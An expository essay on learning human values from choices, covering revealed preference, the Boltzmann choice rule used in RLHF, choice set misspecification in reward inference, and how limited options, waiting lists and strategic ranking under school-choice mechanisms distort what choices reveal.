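# Learning human values from choices shaped by competition and limited options

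## How values are read from choices, and what else a choice reflects

Learning values from choices means estimating what people want from what they pick, ask for or approve of. Economists have long done this with purchases, and developers of AI systems now do it with clicks, demonstrations and ratings. The method is attractive because it doesn't require access to anyone's mind, but choices depend on more than what the chooser wants. People pick from the options they have, which may be few. When many people want the same thing, each has to consider who else is asking for it. Someone who has long been unable to get something may also stop wanting it.

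### Preference, utility and revealed preference

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes it from "good" and "desired", which rate one thing by itself. If a person can compare any two options, and her comparisons never form a cycle, economists can usually summarise them in a utility function u, which gives each option a number so that u(A) is larger than u(B) exactly when she prefers A to B. The simplest utility function records only the order of her preferences, so the scores 3, 2, 1 and the scores 100, 7, 1 describe the same ranking. To find out how much more she wants one thing than another, theorists look at the gambles she would accept, such as a chance of getting A instead of a certain B. Utility in this sense represents preferences, not pleasure, although the word once referred to pleasure.

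In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice and dropping mental states from economics altogether. Most economists did not follow him that far, but the technique of revealed preference survived. Economists use it to infer that a person ranks what she chose at least as high as anything else she could have had. *The Strong Axiom of Revealed Preference*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes two steps. The economist first works out, from prices and the shopper's spending alone, every basket she could have afforded, and then ranks the chosen basket against the others. If a shopper buys rice because she could not afford fish, her choice does not show which she prefers.

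The philosopher Daniel Hausman (2012) rejects the stronger view that preferences are simply the ranking implicit in choices. One objection is that choices also depend on beliefs, which may be wrong. Picking between two sweets may show a preference fairly directly, but picking a university depends on what the applicant thinks will come of it. Another objection is that people have preferences between things they never get to choose between, such as which lottery prize they win.

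### The choice rule

Real people are erratic, so AI researchers mostly use a softened version of revealed preference called Boltzmann rationality:

P(choose a from C) = exp(βu(a)) / Σ exp(βu(c)), summing over every c in C

Here C is the choice set, the options the person chose among; a is the option she picked; c stands for each option in turn; u is her utility function; and exp is the exponential function. The number β sets how closely her choices follow her utilities. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows without limit, her chance of picking the best option approaches 1. With two options, only the difference between their utilities matters. If a is worth one unit more than b, she picks a about 73 per cent of the time when β is 1, and about 95 per cent of the time when β is 3. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) defends the rule as a simplification that captures one important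 fact, that people err most often when two options are close in value.

Reward inference applies the rule in reverse, starting from the choices and an assumed C and looking for the u that would make those choices probable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does this with pairs of outputs from an AI model, where C is the two outputs a person compares. It then trains the model to produce outputs that score highly on the estimated u.

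In *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, Milli (2022) showed how much other behaviour can be modelled in the same way. When someone switches a robot off, for instance, C consists of "switch it off" and "do nothing", and the robot should infer that stopping was better than whatever it was about to do. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) find similar assumptions in recommender systems, which tend to treat the item a user engages with as the one she finds most rewarding. According to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), work on aligning AI with human values still relies on revealed preference.

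The rule has a well-known limitation: it cannot separate β from u, because only their product enters the formula. Doubling every utility and halving β leaves the predicted choices unchanged, and so does reversing the sign of both. Choices alone therefore cannot distinguish a person who reliably picks what she wants from one who reliably picks what she hates. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that even a bias towards simpler explanations does not rule out the explanation that she picks what she hates. The learner therefore has to assume something about how she chooses before it can infer what she values.

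Knowing what was in the choice set C is often much harder than accepting that people are not perverse. When a person compares two outputs on a screen, both she and the learner can see the choice set. In other settings the learner has to guess it, and Milli warns that a wrong guess can spoil the inference. In the extreme case, where b was a person's only option, the rule gives her choice a probability of exp(βu(b)) / exp(βu(b)), which is 1 for any u, so the choice carries no information about what she wants. But a learner that assumes a was also available will infer that she probably prefers b.

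Adjusting β does not fix this, because a person with only one option has not judged badly. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes letting β vary with the context, so that comparisons probably distorted by bias count for less. That is a sensible way to handle bad judgement. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on preference learning, gives the example of doctors who prescribe differently as they tire during the day. A learner should not mistake their fatigue for their medical opinion.

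### One list, four readings

An applicant to secondary school sends a central office a rank-order list of the schools she is asking for, and the office assigns places. The most selective school in the city is not on her list.

Perhaps the student left the school off her form because she never wanted to go there. It is across town and has no music department. Or her exam score may be far below any the school has accepted in recent years, so it was not a feasible option, one she could have obtained by asking. She might also have wanted the school but needed the limited lines on the form for schools more likely to admit her. Or perhaps she wanted it at eleven but stopped after hearing for years that it was not for people like her. Philosophers call the preference she now has an adaptive preference, a preference for an available option that a person holds because better ones were out of reach.

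Nobody could use the list alone to tell these stories apart, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose she may name two schools. An ordinary school is worth 6 to her and has a 60 per cent chance of accepting her. The local school is worth 4 and is certain to accept her. Having no place is worth 0, and the schools decide independently. Naming the ordinary school first and the local one second gives her an expected value of 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.2. The table compares this with the highest expected value she could get by naming the selective school in either position.

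| Why the school is missing | Its worth to her now | Its worth to her at eleven | Her chance of admission | Best list that names it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She never wanted it | 1 | 1 | 10% | 4.0 |
| It was closed to her | 10 | 10 | 0% | 4.0 |
| Listing it would cost her a safer place | 10 | 10 | 10% | 4.6 |
| She has stopped wanting it | 1 | 10 | 10% | 4.0 |

Every row produces the same list, but changing the applicant's situation would separate some of them. If the form had a third line, the applicant who was protecting a safer place would list the selective school first, since that would raise her expected value from 5.2 to 5.68. The others would gain nothing by adding it. If the city guaranteed her a place at any school she chose, the applicant to whom the selective school had been closed would ask for it too. But the applicant who never wanted the school and the one who has stopped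 wanting it differ only in what they felt at eleven. The choice rule has no term for that, so even a learner with perfect information about their options and chances would treat the two alike.

Omissions of this kind are common. Che, Grenet and He (2025), in *Allocating Students to Schools*, collect surveys that compared what applicants said they wanted with the lists they had submitted. In Mexico City, 20 per cent of the students who called a selective school their top choice did not list it first. Fewer than 3 per cent of those students had filled all 20 lines, so the limit on list length explains little of the gap, and the researchers suspect that the students thought they had almost no chance of getting in. In Chile, about 90 per cent of college applicants left lines empty, yet only 43 per cent said they had ranked their true favourite. In Denmark, a fifth of applicants agreed that they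 would change their list if they could get in anywhere, and 60 per cent of those had left out the programme they most wanted.

Naming a dream school in a survey has no consequences, so some of these answers may not be serious. The surveys also detect only applicants who still want a school they left off their list. They miss an applicant who has stopped wanting the school, because she would truthfully say that her list is fine.

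Suppose an AI assistant is helping her with the next round of applications. If she never wanted the selective school, suggesting others like it wastes her time. If it was closed to her, the assistant should first check that it really was. Che and colleagues describe research in New Haven, Connecticut, where applicants often acted on mistaken beliefs about their chances and were considerably worse off as a result. If the school is out of reach, the assistant can look for another way in or a similar school that would take her. If she was protecting her chance at a safer school, her list was a good one, and the assistant should leave it alone until the rules or her chances change. If she has stopped wanting the school, it is much less clear how to help her, because the assistant would override her current view by pressing the school on her but would treat her lack of opportunity as settled by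 dropping it.

Che and colleagues warn that misreading why disadvantaged students avoid selective schools can also mislead a city's policies for closing gaps in opportunity. If officials assume these students don't apply because they aren't interested, they have little reason to make those schools more accessible.

### What she wants, and which of her wants should count

Better records or a well-designed survey could in principle settle the factual question of what the applicant wants, given the options and odds she faced. But even if we knew everything about her, including that she wanted the school at eleven, does not want it now, and would want it again after a year of encouragement, we would still have to decide which of these wants should guide someone acting for her, and how much weight each deserves. This is a normative question, and more data of the same kind will not answer it.

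Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, similarly separates the technical task of giving a system values from the normative task of deciding which values, and concludes that "AI cannot be made ethical just by learning from people's existing choices". He doubts that revealed preferences have authority by themselves, because people choose things that harm them and have preferences about how others should live. People also come to want less when they have had less. He quotes the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that people with few opportunities may be "more easily reconciled to deprivations" than those who grew up with more. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough for alignment, partly because people adapt their preferences to their circumstances.

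One can accept the choice rule as a description of people and still deny that a system should satisfy the preferences it recovers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat these as separate claims, each needing its own defence. The applicant might have left the selective school off her list so that she could walk her brother to his school. Her list would then show her preference accurately but be a poor guide to what is best for her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes more generally that, because people choose out of concern for others as well as themselves, preference cannot be closely tied to both choice and the chooser's own welfare.

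Revealed preference is still a reasonable place to start. Gabriel grants that it works with data a system can get and lets the system respond to people in real time. The alternatives have their own problems. To act on what the applicant would want if she were rational and fully informed, someone has to decide how to correct her current preferences, and there is no easy way to establish what the corrected preferences would be.

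### Why school admissions are a good place to study the problem

School admissions are a matching market, in which price alone does not decide who gets what. As the economist Alvin Roth (2018) explained in his Nobel lecture, Stanford does not keep raising tuition until just enough willing students remain to fill its places, and people cannot work at Google just by choosing to, because Google must also accept them. In the Minneapolis Fed's *Interview with Alvin Roth*, he contrasted such markets with the wheat market, where price alone decides who gets what.

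In a standard model of shopping, the share of customers who buy a product equals the share who like it best among those on sale. Agarwal and Somaini (2019), in *Revealed Preference Analysis of School Choice Models*, point out that this fails for schools, because many students do not get their first choice. A selective school's enrolment reflects its number of seats at least as much as the number of families who want a place there.

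School admissions are still useful to study because they leave detailed records. Central offices often keep the submitted lists, each applicant's priority at each school, the number of seats and the final assignments, and the assignment procedure follows known rules. Schools in these systems usually rank applicants by criteria fixed in advance, such as exam scores or distance from home, so researchers need to estimate only the students' preferences. In hiring or dating, they would have to estimate the preferences of both sides. Where priorities are strict and do not depend on what an applicant asks for, researchers can also reconstruct her choice set, the schools that would have accepted her, which is unusual in studies of choice.

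Agarwal and Somaini note, however, that researchers cannot learn from a student's assignment how much she likes schools that were closed to her. Researchers instead infer this from students with higher scores, assuming that similar students have similar tastes whatever their scores. If low-scoring applicants have learned not to want selective schools, the inferred tastes will not be theirs, though they may resemble what those applicants would have wanted with better scores. Claims about welfare also require that families know what the schools are like and that the researcher has a defensible way to weigh one family's gain against another's loss. Predicting where students would go under different rules requires neither, as long as what families know about the schools stays the same.

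## Options the learner cannot see: hidden limits, scarcity and need

School admissions records often let researchers reconstruct an applicant's choice set, but most learners have no comparable records. A shop's records show what a customer bought but not what she could afford, and a streaming service has no list of the films a viewer noticed. The learner therefore has to assume a choice set. If it assumes the wrong one, AI researchers call the error choice set misspecification.

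### A closed option can look unpopular

Suppose option A is worth 2 to everyone and option B is worth 1, with β = 1. People who can choose either option pick A about 73 per cent of the time. But A is unavailable to 80 per cent of people, who all take B. A's share of all choices is therefore 0.2 × 0.731, or about 0.146.

A learner that assumes everybody could have had A will look for utilities that would produce this share. Under the choice rule with β equal to 1, the gap between two utilities is the logarithm of the ratio between their shares. The learner therefore concludes that B is better by ln(0.854 / 0.146), or about 1.76, when in fact A is better by 1. Collecting more choices only makes it more confident in the wrong answer. With these utilities, even a milder restriction leads the learner to rank B above A, as long as A is closed to more than about 32 per cent of people.

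If the learner can identify the 20 per cent who had both options, it will find that they choose A 73 per cent of the time and recover the true gap of 1. To apply that gap to everyone, it must assume that the other 80 per cent have the same tastes, as researchers do with low-scoring students. That assumption can easily fail because something the researcher cannot observe, such as a shortage of cash, may affect both what a person wants and what she can get, as Molinari (2020) warns in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*.

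Without knowing who had both options, the learner cannot tell whether A is worth more or less than B. If the share of people choosing A is 0.146, the data fit equally well whether A is open to everyone and worth 1.76 less than B, open to half of people and worth 0.88 less, or open to 15 per cent and worth 3.65 more.

### When the inferred values come out backwards

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) was the first formal treatment of the problem in AI. In its opening example, a shopper notices only an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging and buys it, although a cheaper, fuller bag is available beside it. A robot assumes that she considered both bags and concludes that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

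If a person picks an option the learner had ruled out, the learner can detect that its assumption was wrong and fall back on some safe behaviour. The researchers therefore studied errors that cannot be detected this way. They sorted these errors by how the assumed choice set differs from the real one, and by whether the best option in either set was open to the person. This gives five classes, shown here with the average harm each caused in their experiments.

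| Class | What the learner assumes she could choose | Was the best option open to her? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Only some of the options she had | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | All the options she had, and others | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Some of the options she had, and others | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | All the options she had, and others | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Some of the options she had, and others | No | 2.059 |

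The experiments used four simulated grids, each 20 squares by 20 and partly covered by lava. A robot starts in one corner and earns a reward for reaching the opposite one. A simulated person shows it the best route in her choice set, but it doesn't know how much she minds lava or extra steps. The robot estimates her values twice, first with her real choice set and then with a wrong one, and plans a route from each estimate. Regret is how much worse the second route scores than the first by her true values, so a negative figure means that the wrong set led to a better route. The researchers ran 24 trials for each class, using randomly generated choice sets.

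The median regret was zero in every class because most errors changed the robot's beliefs but not its route. The high average for B3 comes from a few cases with very high regret. The worst had a regret of 24.7, compared with 1.6 for the worst case in B2.

A B3 error can reverse the inferred values. In one example, a person has two long routes through lava and picks the one with slightly less. The robot's assumed set leaves out the route she rejected and includes shorter routes with less lava. Compared with these, her route is the longest and has the most lava, so the robot infers that she likes lava and long walks. When the chosen option is the worst in the assumed set, the learner's estimate moves directly away from what the person wants.

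A B2 error is usually milder because the assumed set still contains every option she had, including those she turned down. Freedman and colleagues note that this helps only if she had more than one option. In the example of A and B, most people had only B. The assumed set contains nothing worse than B, so the learner infers that they prefer B to A when they actually prefer A, even though it has left out none of their options. People with the fewest options are therefore especially easy to misread.

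The researchers also proved that some errors cancel out. Suppose a person would make the same choice from set X as from set Y. If her real set is X and the robot assumes Y, it may do worse than it would with the right set. If her real set is Y and the robot assumes X, the choice is the same but the sets are swapped, so the robot does better by the same amount. When the two mix-ups are equally likely, expected regret is zero. This explains why the figures for A1 and A2 mirror each other.

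The theorem is less reassuring for learners that overlook poverty or entry requirements. They consistently assume that people had options they lacked, often including the one the person would have chosen. Neither condition of the theorem then holds. Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers lean towards assuming a large choice set, since this makes A2 errors more likely and B3 errors less likely. That may work when choice sets vary at random, as in most of their trials, but a larger set also includes more good options that the person never had. They also suggest that the robot could look for choices that make little sense given the assumed set and ask the person what she could have done, which seems safer.

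They also built a fifth grid with a more lifelike mistake. The person considered only routes that ended at the goal, but the robot assumed she had also considered a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. This false assumption produced a regret of 0.666. The researchers left tests with real human biases and more realistic settings to later work. Other machine-learning researchers have developed ways to infer hidden constraints from behaviour, and economists have worked on a version of the problem since the 1970s.

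### Recovering hidden limits from choices

Economists use the term "consideration set" for the options a person actually weighs. An option may be outside the set because she missed it or because some unseen constraint ruled it out. The simplest way to learn what was in the set is to collect separate evidence, such as by asking shoppers which products they considered or tracking their eyes. Researchers can also look for something that affects what people consider but not what they like. Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2019), in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, list both methods among the usual remedies, along with assuming that people's choice sets are unrelated to their tastes.

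*What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?* (Abaluck and Adams-Prassl, 2021) showed that a learner can sometimes detect hidden limits from the choices themselves. In standard models where people consider every option, a $10 rise in the price of A sends as many people to B as a $10 rise in the price of B sends to A. When price also affects which options people consider, this symmetry can fail.

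In an invented example, customers keep a default insurance plan unless they switch to a rival. Only 40 per cent of customers are paying attention, and half of them choose the rival, so it has 20 per cent of the market. If the default plan's price rises by $10, the rival's share among attentive customers rises from 50 to 51 per cent, and the increase prompts another 2 per cent of all customers to start paying attention. The rival then has 0.42 × 0.51, or 21.42 per cent, of the market, a gain of 1.42 percentage points. If the rival's price rises by $10 instead, the default's share among attentive customers also rises by one point, but no more customers start paying attention, so the default gains only 0.4 percentage points.

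The two gains differ by 1.02 points. Dividing this by the rival's 20 per cent share gives about 5 per cent, the proportional increase in attentive customers, from 40 to 42 in every 100. To find how many were attentive to begin with, researchers add up such changes across a range of prices. They need a starting point, such as the assumption that everyone would look around if the default became expensive enough.

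Abaluck and Adams-Prassl tested the approach on 149 Yale students. Each student had $25 and made 50 choices from random subsets of ten bookstore products at random prices, then received one of those choices and the change. The researchers had made some products appear rarely, and made every product more likely to appear when its price was higher. They then tried to recover the students' tastes without using the record of which products each student had been shown.

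A standard model that assumed all ten products were always available estimated the effect of price at −0.054. The benchmark, calculated from the options students actually saw, was −0.173. Expensive products had appeared more often, so students bought them more often, and the standard model therefore underestimated how much high prices deterred them. It also underestimated the appeal of a rarely shown product, which scored 1.41 below the comparison product in the standard model but 0.37 above it in the benchmark, a reversal similar to the one with A and B. The new method estimated the price effect at between −0.157 and −0.196, depending on how the researchers fitted it, and ranked the rare product above the comparison product. Its estimates for rare products were imprecise, as they should be when based on few choices.

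The test favoured the method, because the researchers generated the subsets by the same kind of process that their model assumes. The method also works only if something observable, such as price, changes what people consider. If A is closed to the same 80 per cent of people at every price, the price effects stay symmetrical and the method does not detect the restriction. It also assumes that the unobserved causes of attention are unrelated to unobserved tastes, which is hard to believe where poverty or discouragement could affect both.

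Barseghyan and colleagues drop that assumption and allow choice sets and tastes to be related in any way, so their method gives a range of possible answers instead of a single estimate. For example, if records showed that A was open to at most a quarter of people, then at least 58 per cent of those who could have chosen A must have done so. Under the choice rule, A is then worth at least 0.34 more than B to them. This bound wouldn't give the exact gap, but it would show that the learner had ranked A and B in the wrong order.

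Whether a policy helps people can depend on whether their choices reflect preference or inattention. In Medicare Part D, the American prescription drug insurance programme, more than 90 per cent of members keep the same plan from year to year. Suppose the government moved them to cheaper plans and let them opt out. If members stay because switching is a burden, they would either opt out or end up worse off. If they stay because they aren't looking at other plans, they could gain. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl estimated that inattention was widespread but that switching was also a real burden. In their estimates, moving everyone would bring negligible benefits on average, while moving only those who would save at least $300 would bring large benefits.

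### Why a limit can look like a dislike

*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines inverse constrained reinforcement learning as using experts' demonstrations to infer the unstated constraints they follow. Suppose a delivery driver wants to arrive quickly but always takes the long way round a park. If the learner is already given her goal of speed, it can work out the fastest routes, compare them with the ones she takes, and look for a constraint that would explain the difference, such as a ban on vans in the park.

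Or perhaps she hates driving through the park. The choice rule makes these explanations hard to separate, because removing an option from C has the same effect as giving it a utility of minus infinity. A strong but finite dislike has nearly the same effect. With β = 1, a driver who rates the park route 10 units below the long way round would take it about once in 22,000 trips. Someone who watched her for a thousand trips would probably never see her take it.

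Raising the stakes can help the learner tell a dislike from a hidden limit. If an urgent delivery makes the park route worth 12 units more to the driver, one who merely dislikes it will now take it about 88 per cent of the time, while one whose van cannot enter will still go round. Opening the park to vans would also separate the two cases. When neither kind of evidence is available, the learner does better to treat both explanations as possible. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) takes a step in this direction by estimating how probable each candidate constraint is, whereas earlier methods settled on one.

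Whether the driver avoids the park because she dislikes it or because vans are banned may hardly matter for a robot that only has to copy her routes through the same town, since it should avoid the park either way. The difference matters a great deal for an assistant that plans her route in another city, because a dislike of parks would still apply there and the ban would not. Knowing that she obeys the ban also doesn't show whether she supports it. She may approve of keeping vans out of parks, or she may resent a rule that makes her lose half an hour a day.

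### Waiting lists and urgent need

An option can also be open to someone who cannot meet its demands, such as a long wait. Public housing in the United States is scarce, and families have to wait longer for the better developments. In a draft of *Targeting In-Kind Transfers Through Market Design*, Waldinger (2019) used the waiting lists of Cambridge, Massachusetts, to estimate what applicants wanted. The data cover 1,726 households that applied for two- and three-bedroom family flats between 2010 and 2014. There were about five applicants for each vacancy.

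An applicant first chose up to three of the city's thirteen developments. She later received a letter giving her position on each list and asking her to choose one. When a flat became available there, she could accept it or lose her place and be unable to reapply for a year. Among people who got a flat, average waits ranged from 1.58 years at one development to 3.75 at another.

In Waldinger's model, the value of a flat in development j after a wait of t years is proportional to

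e^(−ρt) × (v_j − v_0)

Here v_j is how good life there would be, v_0 is how good the applicant's life is where she would otherwise live, and ρ is the rate at which she discounts the future. Suppose two applicants both rate a good flat at 10 and a poor one at 8. The wait is five years for the good flat and one year for the poor one. Let ρ be 0.1, which is higher than Waldinger's estimate but makes the effect easy to see. One applicant is living tolerably with relatives, so her v_0 is 6. The good flat is worth 2.43 to her and the poor one 1.81, so she waits for the good one. The other faces eviction, so her v_0 is 0. The good flat is worth 6.07 to her and the poor one 7.24, so she takes the poor one. Both women rate the flats identically, but a learner that looked only at their choices would infer that they have opposite tastes.

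Cambridge applicants did respond to waiting times. Because the lists moved unevenly, people who had picked the same three developments received different positions in their letters. Waldinger found that a development with a 1 per cent longer expected wait was about 4 per cent less likely to be an applicant's final choice. This estimate would be misleading if people with different tastes had tended to receive different positions. In the online appendix to the published paper (2021), Waldinger found no link between positions and applicants' income or race, given their original three choices, but did find one with household size.

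The estimates suggest that half of the applicants would have accepted a flat in any development, while 15 per cent would have accepted three developments at most. Those who would have accepted any development had much lower incomes and worse alternatives. They still cared where they lived, because applicants in general had strong preferences between developments. For the median applicant, living in her first choice instead of her second was worth as much as $563 a year in cash.

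Some cities use this pattern to reach people in need. They offer each applicant the first flat available anywhere and remove those who refuse it from the list, so people with better alternatives tend to drop out. In Waldinger's simulations, replacing choice with this system lowered the average income of the people housed from $18,252 to $16,903. But the share living in their favourite development fell from 52 to 8 per cent, and the average value of a place to its tenant fell by about a third, from $15,243 a year to $10,406. In the abstract of the published paper (2021), Waldinger likewise puts the loss at more than 30 per cent and concludes that only a strong preference for redistribution could justify it.

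Looking at households' incomes was a less wasteful way to find out who was poor. Giving priority to those earning under $15,000, while still letting them choose a development, lowered tenants' average income to $13,505 without reducing the average value of a place. *How (Not) to Allocate Affordable Housing* (Arnosti and Shi, 2019) similarly argues that cities can give applicants more choice and use observable characteristics to direct housing to those who most need it. A learner could likewise find out how someone lives now before inferring anything from the flat she accepted.

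The link between acceptance and need rests partly on Waldinger's assumption that, among applicants who look alike on paper, those keenest to get any flat have the worst alternatives. Some of them may just like public housing more. Telling the two apart would have required separate data on where applicants would otherwise have lived, which were not available. A late application also does not necessarily mean that a household had no need earlier. *Strategic Waiting in Centralized Matching* (2023) describes research in which households delayed applying for public housing for strategic reasons.

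### What people will pay, and what they can afford

Money creates a similar confusion. Poverty can make some options unaffordable, and it makes each dollar spent on the rest matter more. *Risk Preference Types, Limited Consideration, and Welfare* (2023) points out that researchers often cannot see the budget limits that rule options out.

In *Redistribution Through Markets*, Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour (2021) model buyers who differ both in how much they value a good and in how much they value an extra dollar. A buyer who values the good at v and each dollar at λ will pay at most v / λ. Suppose a rich buyer values a heater at 10 and each dollar at 0.1, while a poor buyer values it at 20 and each dollar at 0.5. The rich buyer will pay up to $100 and the poor buyer up to $40. A learner that assumes a dollar is worth the same to everyone will conclude that the rich buyer wants the heater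 two and a half times as much as the poor buyer, when the poor buyer actually wants it twice as much.

Watching them shop at other prices wouldn't solve this. Doubling both v and λ leaves v / λ unchanged, so a buyer who chooses without error would make the same purchases at any price. Purchases can show how one person ranks a heater against other things she could buy with the money. To compare how much she wants it with how much someone else does, the learner also needs evidence about how much money matters to each of them, and a view about how to compare one person's gain with another's.

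Policymakers can still learn about need from what people will pay. According to *Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design* (2025), a government that cannot send money directly to those who need it most may be justified in using price controls or rationing, because people's behaviour in a market can reveal who is poor. *Optimal In-Kind Redistribution* (2024) adds that a publicly provided version of a good can be easier to justify when the people the government most wants to help are willing to pay the least. In both cases a low offer may be a sign of need, whereas an ordinary learner would take it as a sign of weak desire.

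Scarcity might also affect how people choose, even when it doesn't change what they want. In *Scarcity Frames Value* (2015), Shah, Shafir and Mullainathan reported that people short of money were less easily swayed by irrelevant details when judging what something was worth, apparently because they compared it with other things they needed. If so, a learner that assumes everyone chooses in the same way will mistake some of better-off people's responses to irrelevant details for preferences. But the evidence on the psychology of scarcity is mixed. When O'Donnell and colleagues repeated 20 studies from the wider field in 2021, some results replicated strongly and others clearly failed to. A learner therefore has better grounds for checking what a poor person could afford than for assuming that poverty has changed her judgement.

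## When people have reason to ask for something other than what they want

A learner can know every option a person had and still misread her choice if other people wanted the same things. When there are more people than places, what she gets depends partly on what she asks for, and she may do better by not asking for her first choice. Strategic shading means asking for something other than what one most wants, or understating how much one wants it, to improve the expected result. A buyer who pretends not to care about a rug is shading, and so is someone who avoids clicking on videos she enjoys so that a recommendation system won't send her more.

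People who shade would happily name their favourite if doing so didn't put them at a disadvantage. Shading differs from a mistake, where someone misunderstands the rules and hides her favourite when this can only hurt her. It also differs from a change of mind, where what the person wants has changed. In New York City, more than 70 per cent of the families who reapplied after their first high school assignment reversed their original rankings. According to research that Che and colleagues describe, most had learned something new about the schools, so their first lists may have been honest.

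Changing the rules can help separate these cases. Someone who was shading will ask for her favourite once it is safe to do so. Someone who is confused may carry on as before, and someone who has changed her mind will still ask for the other school. But a shaded list depends on what the applicant believes about her chances, and those beliefs can be wrong. In New Haven, families' estimates of their chances of admission were off by as much as 37 percentage points on average, and many did not realise that ranking a school lower made them less likely to get in.

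### Immediate and deferred acceptance

Whether students gain by ranking schools in an order other than their true preference depends on how the central office turns lists into places. Under immediate acceptance, also called the Boston mechanism, each school starts by admitting the students who ranked it first, in order of priority, until it is full. These places are final. The office then fills any places left in the same way from the remaining students' second choices, and continues down the lists until everyone has a place or has run out of choices.

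Deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described in 1962, also begins with first choices, but schools accept students only provisionally. A student who is rejected applies to the next school on her list. That school compares her with the students it has already accepted, keeps those with the highest priority and rejects the rest. The places become final when there are no more rejections.

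An example adapted from Che and colleagues shows the difference. North has two places, and South and East have one each. Ana and Ben rank North first, then South, then East. Carla and Dan rank South first, then North, then East. Carla has the highest priority at South. Dan has the highest priority at North, followed by Ana and then Ben.

Under immediate acceptance, North admits Ana and Ben in the first round, while South admits Carla and rejects Dan. Dan then applies to North, where he has the highest priority, but it is already full, so he ends up at East. He would have got into North if he had ranked it first. Under deferred acceptance, ranking South first does not hurt Dan. After South rejects him, he applies to North, which accepts him, keeps Ana, and rejects Ben. Ben's priority at South is too low, so he goes to East.

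Deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for students, meaning that no student can gain by misreporting what she wants. A school considers only her priority, not how high she ranked it or how many other schools have already rejected her, so ranking her favourite first does not reduce her chances anywhere else. If she put a safer school first, she might get a place there even though her favourite would have taken her. Under immediate acceptance, by contrast, everyone who ranks a school first goes ahead of everyone who ranks it second.

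The guarantee holds only if students can list as many schools as they like at no cost. When they can list only a few, leaving out a long shot to make room for a safer school can still help, as it did for the applicant who could name only two schools. Limits like this are common. Applicants to New York City's middle schools can list 12 of about 450 programmes, and applicants to Chilean universities can list 10 of about 1,400. Agarwal and Somaini (2018), in *Demand Analysis Using Strategic Reports*, surveyed school systems around the world and knew of only two, in Boston and Amsterdam, that then used a procedure students could not manipulate.

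### What a first choice shows

Consider an applicant facing immediate acceptance who values schools a, b and c at 10, 8 and 2. She has a 0.3 chance of getting into a if she lists it first, and a 0.9 chance of getting into b if she lists that first. Both will be full by the second round, but c is certain to have room. Her expected values are:

- truthful list, with a first: 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4
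- shaded list, with b first: 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 2 = 7.4

She does much better by listing b first. A learner that took her list at face value would conclude that she values a less than b, and so at less than 8. But if a is worth v and the values of b and c stay the same, listing a first gives her 0.3v + 1.4, which is more than the 7.4 she gets from listing b first only if v is greater than 20. Her list therefore shows only that a is worth less than 20 to her. She could value a at 19, more than twice as much as b, and still submit the same list.

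If she had listed a first, the learner could have inferred that a was worth at least 20, assuming she was choosing the best list. So lists submitted under immediate acceptance can reveal something about how strongly people want a contested school, because those who want it only a little more than the alternative have reason to ask for the alternative. Under deferred acceptance, students cannot show how strongly they want a school. Theorists have argued that immediate acceptance may therefore be better at giving places to the students who value them most. Agarwal and Somaini estimated that the average student in Cambridge, Massachusetts, would slightly prefer the city's version of immediate acceptance to deferred acceptance, by the equivalent of living 0.08 miles closer to school. This estimate assumes that families choose the best list they can. The advantage shrinks if their beliefs about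 their chances are biased, and it reverses if everyone ranks schools honestly.

The threshold of 20 also depends on what the applicant believes. If she thought listing a first gave her a 0.6 chance of getting it, listing b first would show that a was worth less than 11 to her. Economists who infer what applicants want from their lists therefore have to estimate applicants' beliefs as well as their preferences.

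Suppose instead that the city uses deferred acceptance, and that her chances are 0.3 at a and 0.9 at b, decided independently and wherever she ranks them. The truthful list is now worth 8.18 and the list with b first 7.64. In a real city these chances would change as other families changed their lists, but ranking the schools truthfully would still be her best strategy. If she could list only one school, however, she would again do better by not naming her first choice, because asking for b alone would be worth 7.2 and asking for a alone would be worth 3, counting no place as 0.

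Students do not always gain by shading under immediate acceptance. *Ex Ante Efficiency in School Choice Mechanisms* reports that in a symmetric setting honest lists can be an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by shading as long as everyone else is honest. Shading helps in the three-school example because a is much harder to get into than b.

### Do families really shade?

In *School choice*, Chen and Sönmez (2006) tested these two procedures and a third at the University of Michigan, with 144 participants for each. Groups of 36 competed for 36 places at seven schools. Each participant had priority at one local school and received up to $16 depending on where she was placed, so the researchers knew which schools she should want. In a setting designed to resemble a real city, with two small, good schools that most participants wanted, 13.9 per cent submitted truthful lists under immediate acceptance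 and 72.2 per cent under deferred acceptance. When the researchers assigned the payments at random, the figures were 27.8 and 55.6 per cent.

The comparison slightly favours deferred acceptance. To count as truthful under immediate acceptance, most participants had to rank all seven schools in their true order of preference. Under deferred acceptance, they only had to be truthful down to their local school, since nothing ranked below it could affect where they went. Still, participants whose favourite was one of the two small schools were less likely than others to be truthful under immediate acceptance, but not under deferred acceptance. A response to competition explains this pattern better than general confusion does.

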